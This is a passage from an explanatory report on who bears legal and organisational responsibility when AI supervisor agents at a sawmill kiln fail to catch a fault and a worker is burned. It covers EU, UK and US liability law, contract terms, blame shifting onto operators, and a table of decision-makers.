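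The burned worker could therefore claim against the integrator as the manufacturer of the agents. He could also claim against the model provider as the maker of a component, if the model itself was defective. He doesn't have to prove that either was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

It is hard to say whether one bad approval makes a supervisor agent defective. The legal test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The integrator could say that it sold an agent with a stated miss rate of 10%, for use only with a working trip, and that this was one of the misses. The worker could answer that the agent missed jammed vents in 4 of 30 simulator runs, and that the integrator could have prevented this by simply comparing two readings. The worker seems to have the better argument on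 these facts, but he needs the test results to make it.

The Directive helps him get them. Once he has shown enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the integrator doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the worker shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The integrator can try to rebut these presumptions, but it would need good records of its own.

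The technician's mistake doesn't reduce what the integrator owes the worker, although the integrator may be able to recover part of the money from the plant owner. The Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the owner can't use it to claim for the charred timber or the kiln. Whether the owner can recover those losses depends on the contract.

An owner that develops its own agents counts as a manufacturer even if it never sells them. As an employer, it also has duties under the national laws that implement the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work. It remains responsible even if it hires outside experts, and even though its workers have safety duties of their own. How an injured worker gets compensation from the employer varies by country. In some countries, a public accident insurer pays and the worker usually can't sue the employer.

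### The United Kingdom and the United States

Neither country has a general law like the AI Act, so older rules on workplaces and products would decide most of the case.

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires an employer to protect its staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the owner has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. That would be difficult here, because a bypass timer is cheap and the assessor had recommended one. The Act also puts duties on companies that design or supply equipment for use at work, and on employees, who must take reasonable care. Prosecutors can charge a director personally if the offence resulted from the director's consent, connivance or neglect.

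The worker would normally seek compensation by suing the owner for negligence. A 1969 law on defective equipment also makes an employer liable for defects that are a supplier's fault. If a court accepted the agents as part of the kiln's equipment, the worker would not have to find out which software company made the mistake. A claim against the software companies is less certain, because Britain's strict product liability law of 1987 covers goods, and a model rented over the internet may not count as goods. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing that law in 2025.

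Northern Ireland is partly under EU rules. The Windsor Framework, the agreement on its trade after Brexit, includes the EU's machinery law, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The federal sawmill standard has a section on drying kilns that deals with matters such as escape doors. A separate standard on process safety management covers plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It wouldn't cover a steam-heated kiln, but it would require a refinery with the same agents to have a written procedure for changes to its technology, equipment and procedures. That procedure would apply to installing the agents and, arguably, to each new version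 of the model.

An injured American worker usually gets workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault but in most cases bars a lawsuit against the employer. The worker's lawyers would therefore try to sue the integrator and the model provider, even if the employer had made the worst mistakes. They could claim negligence or a defective product under state law, but courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, including a claim against Google as the maker of a component. That ruling came early in a case about a teenager's suicide, so it is only a rough guide to how courts would treat industrial software.

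The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). A worker at a customer's plant is a third party to the developer, but a court would still have to decide whether the supervisor's wrong approval counts as an action against him.

### What the contracts leave to the plant owner

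Model providers limit their share of such losses through their contracts. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including "product safety components", without human review. In 2025, Amazon Web Services' terms for its AI services excluded hazardous environments and critical systems where a failure could seriously injure someone, and made customers responsible for any such use. A supervisor agent that acts on its own approvals could breach either set of terms. The provider could then close the account, leaving the kiln without a supervisor agent.

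Liability caps matter more for ordinary losses. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. If each of the kiln's 36,500 yearly reviews costs 2 cents, the owner pays €730 a year and could recover roughly that much at most, far less than it would lose on one charred load of oak.

These clauses bind only the companies that agree to them, not an injured worker. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't let a company use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. British law likewise prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In practice, a cap mostly determines which company pays, usually the one closest to the plant.

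Excluding high-risk uses also affects the original provider's duties under the AI Act. A customer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider normally has to give that customer documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But under the Omnibus, it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The European Commission's draft guidelines add that a ban in the terms of service doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's own examples or marketing promote such uses.

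A separate rule still requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. It is unclear how this rule fits with the exemption. For the boiler, an integrator should get the agreement before choosing a model, because a supplier that bans the use has little reason to sign one later.

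The kiln's owner can negotiate with the integrator even if it can't with the model provider. It should ask for uncapped liability for injuries, access to test results after an accident, and enough notice of a model's withdrawal to finish the five-month retest. It should also check whether its insurance policy excludes harm from generative AI, because American insurers have had standard clauses since January 2026 that they can add to general liability policies for this purpose.

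### Blaming the nearest person

Colleagues, newspapers and managers may blame someone other than the party that courts or contracts require to pay. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person who takes this blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts concentrated on the operators' and pilots' errors.

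A 2018 crash in Arizona fits the pattern. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about drivers' complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

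The driver did do something wrong, but the case shows how responsibility can end up with the person who had the fewest choices. The kiln's operator was in a weaker position than the driver, with 50 kilns, a boiler fault and nine minutes. An accident report that gave "operator failed to respond to alarm" as the cause would be accurate but would leave the staffing, the bypasses and the agents unchanged.

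Some buyers see human oversight as a reason to stop worrying about the AI. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a warning that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea". If the owner adds an operator mainly so that somebody is formally in charge, the operator mainly serves to take the blame.

A system still needs a named person who is responsible for it, but that person need not be the operator. If responsibility is spread over five companies and a dozen employees, each can blame another, and nobody has a strong reason to fix the bypass problem. Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod disaster criticised by name senior officers, managers and engineers who had made decisions about the aircraft's safety years before the flight.

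A company must do more than name a responsible person. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't count as oversight. Companies need to show who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the scholar Ben Green's stricter proposal for governments' use of algorithms. The institution would first have to justify and evaluate the system and submit it for democratic approval. A sawmill owner doesn't need a public vote but can still justify and evaluate the system, using drills to show that an operator with 50 kilns can answer the alarm in nine minutes. If the drills fail, the owner should change the staffing or the alarm before holding any operator responsible for answering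 it.

### Who decides what

Responsibility is fairest and most useful when it goes to whoever has the information, authority and time to make the decision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has a scheme for this for developers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the scheme's four parts as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the kiln, these could go respectively to a director, the managers who run the process, a safety engineer and an outside assessor.

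| Decision | Who answers for it | What that person needs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits on heat and vents | Process manager | The hazard study and simulator results | Safety engineer |
| Accepting the remaining risk | A director of the plant owner | The safety case with its open doubts, and the power to refuse | Outside assessor |
| Approving new models, prompts and sensors | Process manager, using the integrator's test results | Notice from suppliers, and the right to keep the old version | Safety engineer |
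| Bypassing the trip | Maintenance manager | A timer, and a list of open bypasses | Operator, at each shift change |
| Stopping the agents | Control-room operator, alone and at once | A switch that the agents can't reach, and the fixed drying schedule | Plant manager, only afterwards |
| Keeping the logs | Head of records, outside production | Storage that nobody can edit | Outside assessor, by retrieving a sample |

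According to the table, responsibility for the accident falls to the maintenance manager, who had no timer, and the director, who let the agents act without one. Operators need a promise that nobody will punish them for stopping the agents unnecessarily. If one operator is reprimanded for a needless stop, the next will wait to be sure a stop is necessary, and nine minutes leaves little time for that.

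The table covers the plant, so it doesn't list the integrator or the model provider as decision-makers. They still answer for what they supply, and the contract should require them to provide the test results and notices in the third column.

The legal minimum for keeping logs is too short for settling a dispute. The AI Act requires six months where Article 26 applies, and the Machinery Regulation requires a year for data on the decisions of software-based safety systems. But an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, and the manufacturer's liability normally lasts for ten years after it supplied the product. At 100 kilobytes per record, the kiln's 36,500 decisions a year take up less than 4 gigabytes, so the owner can easily keep every record for ten years. The log should include the bypasses of the trip as well as the agents' verdicts,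 since an investigator would need both in this accident.
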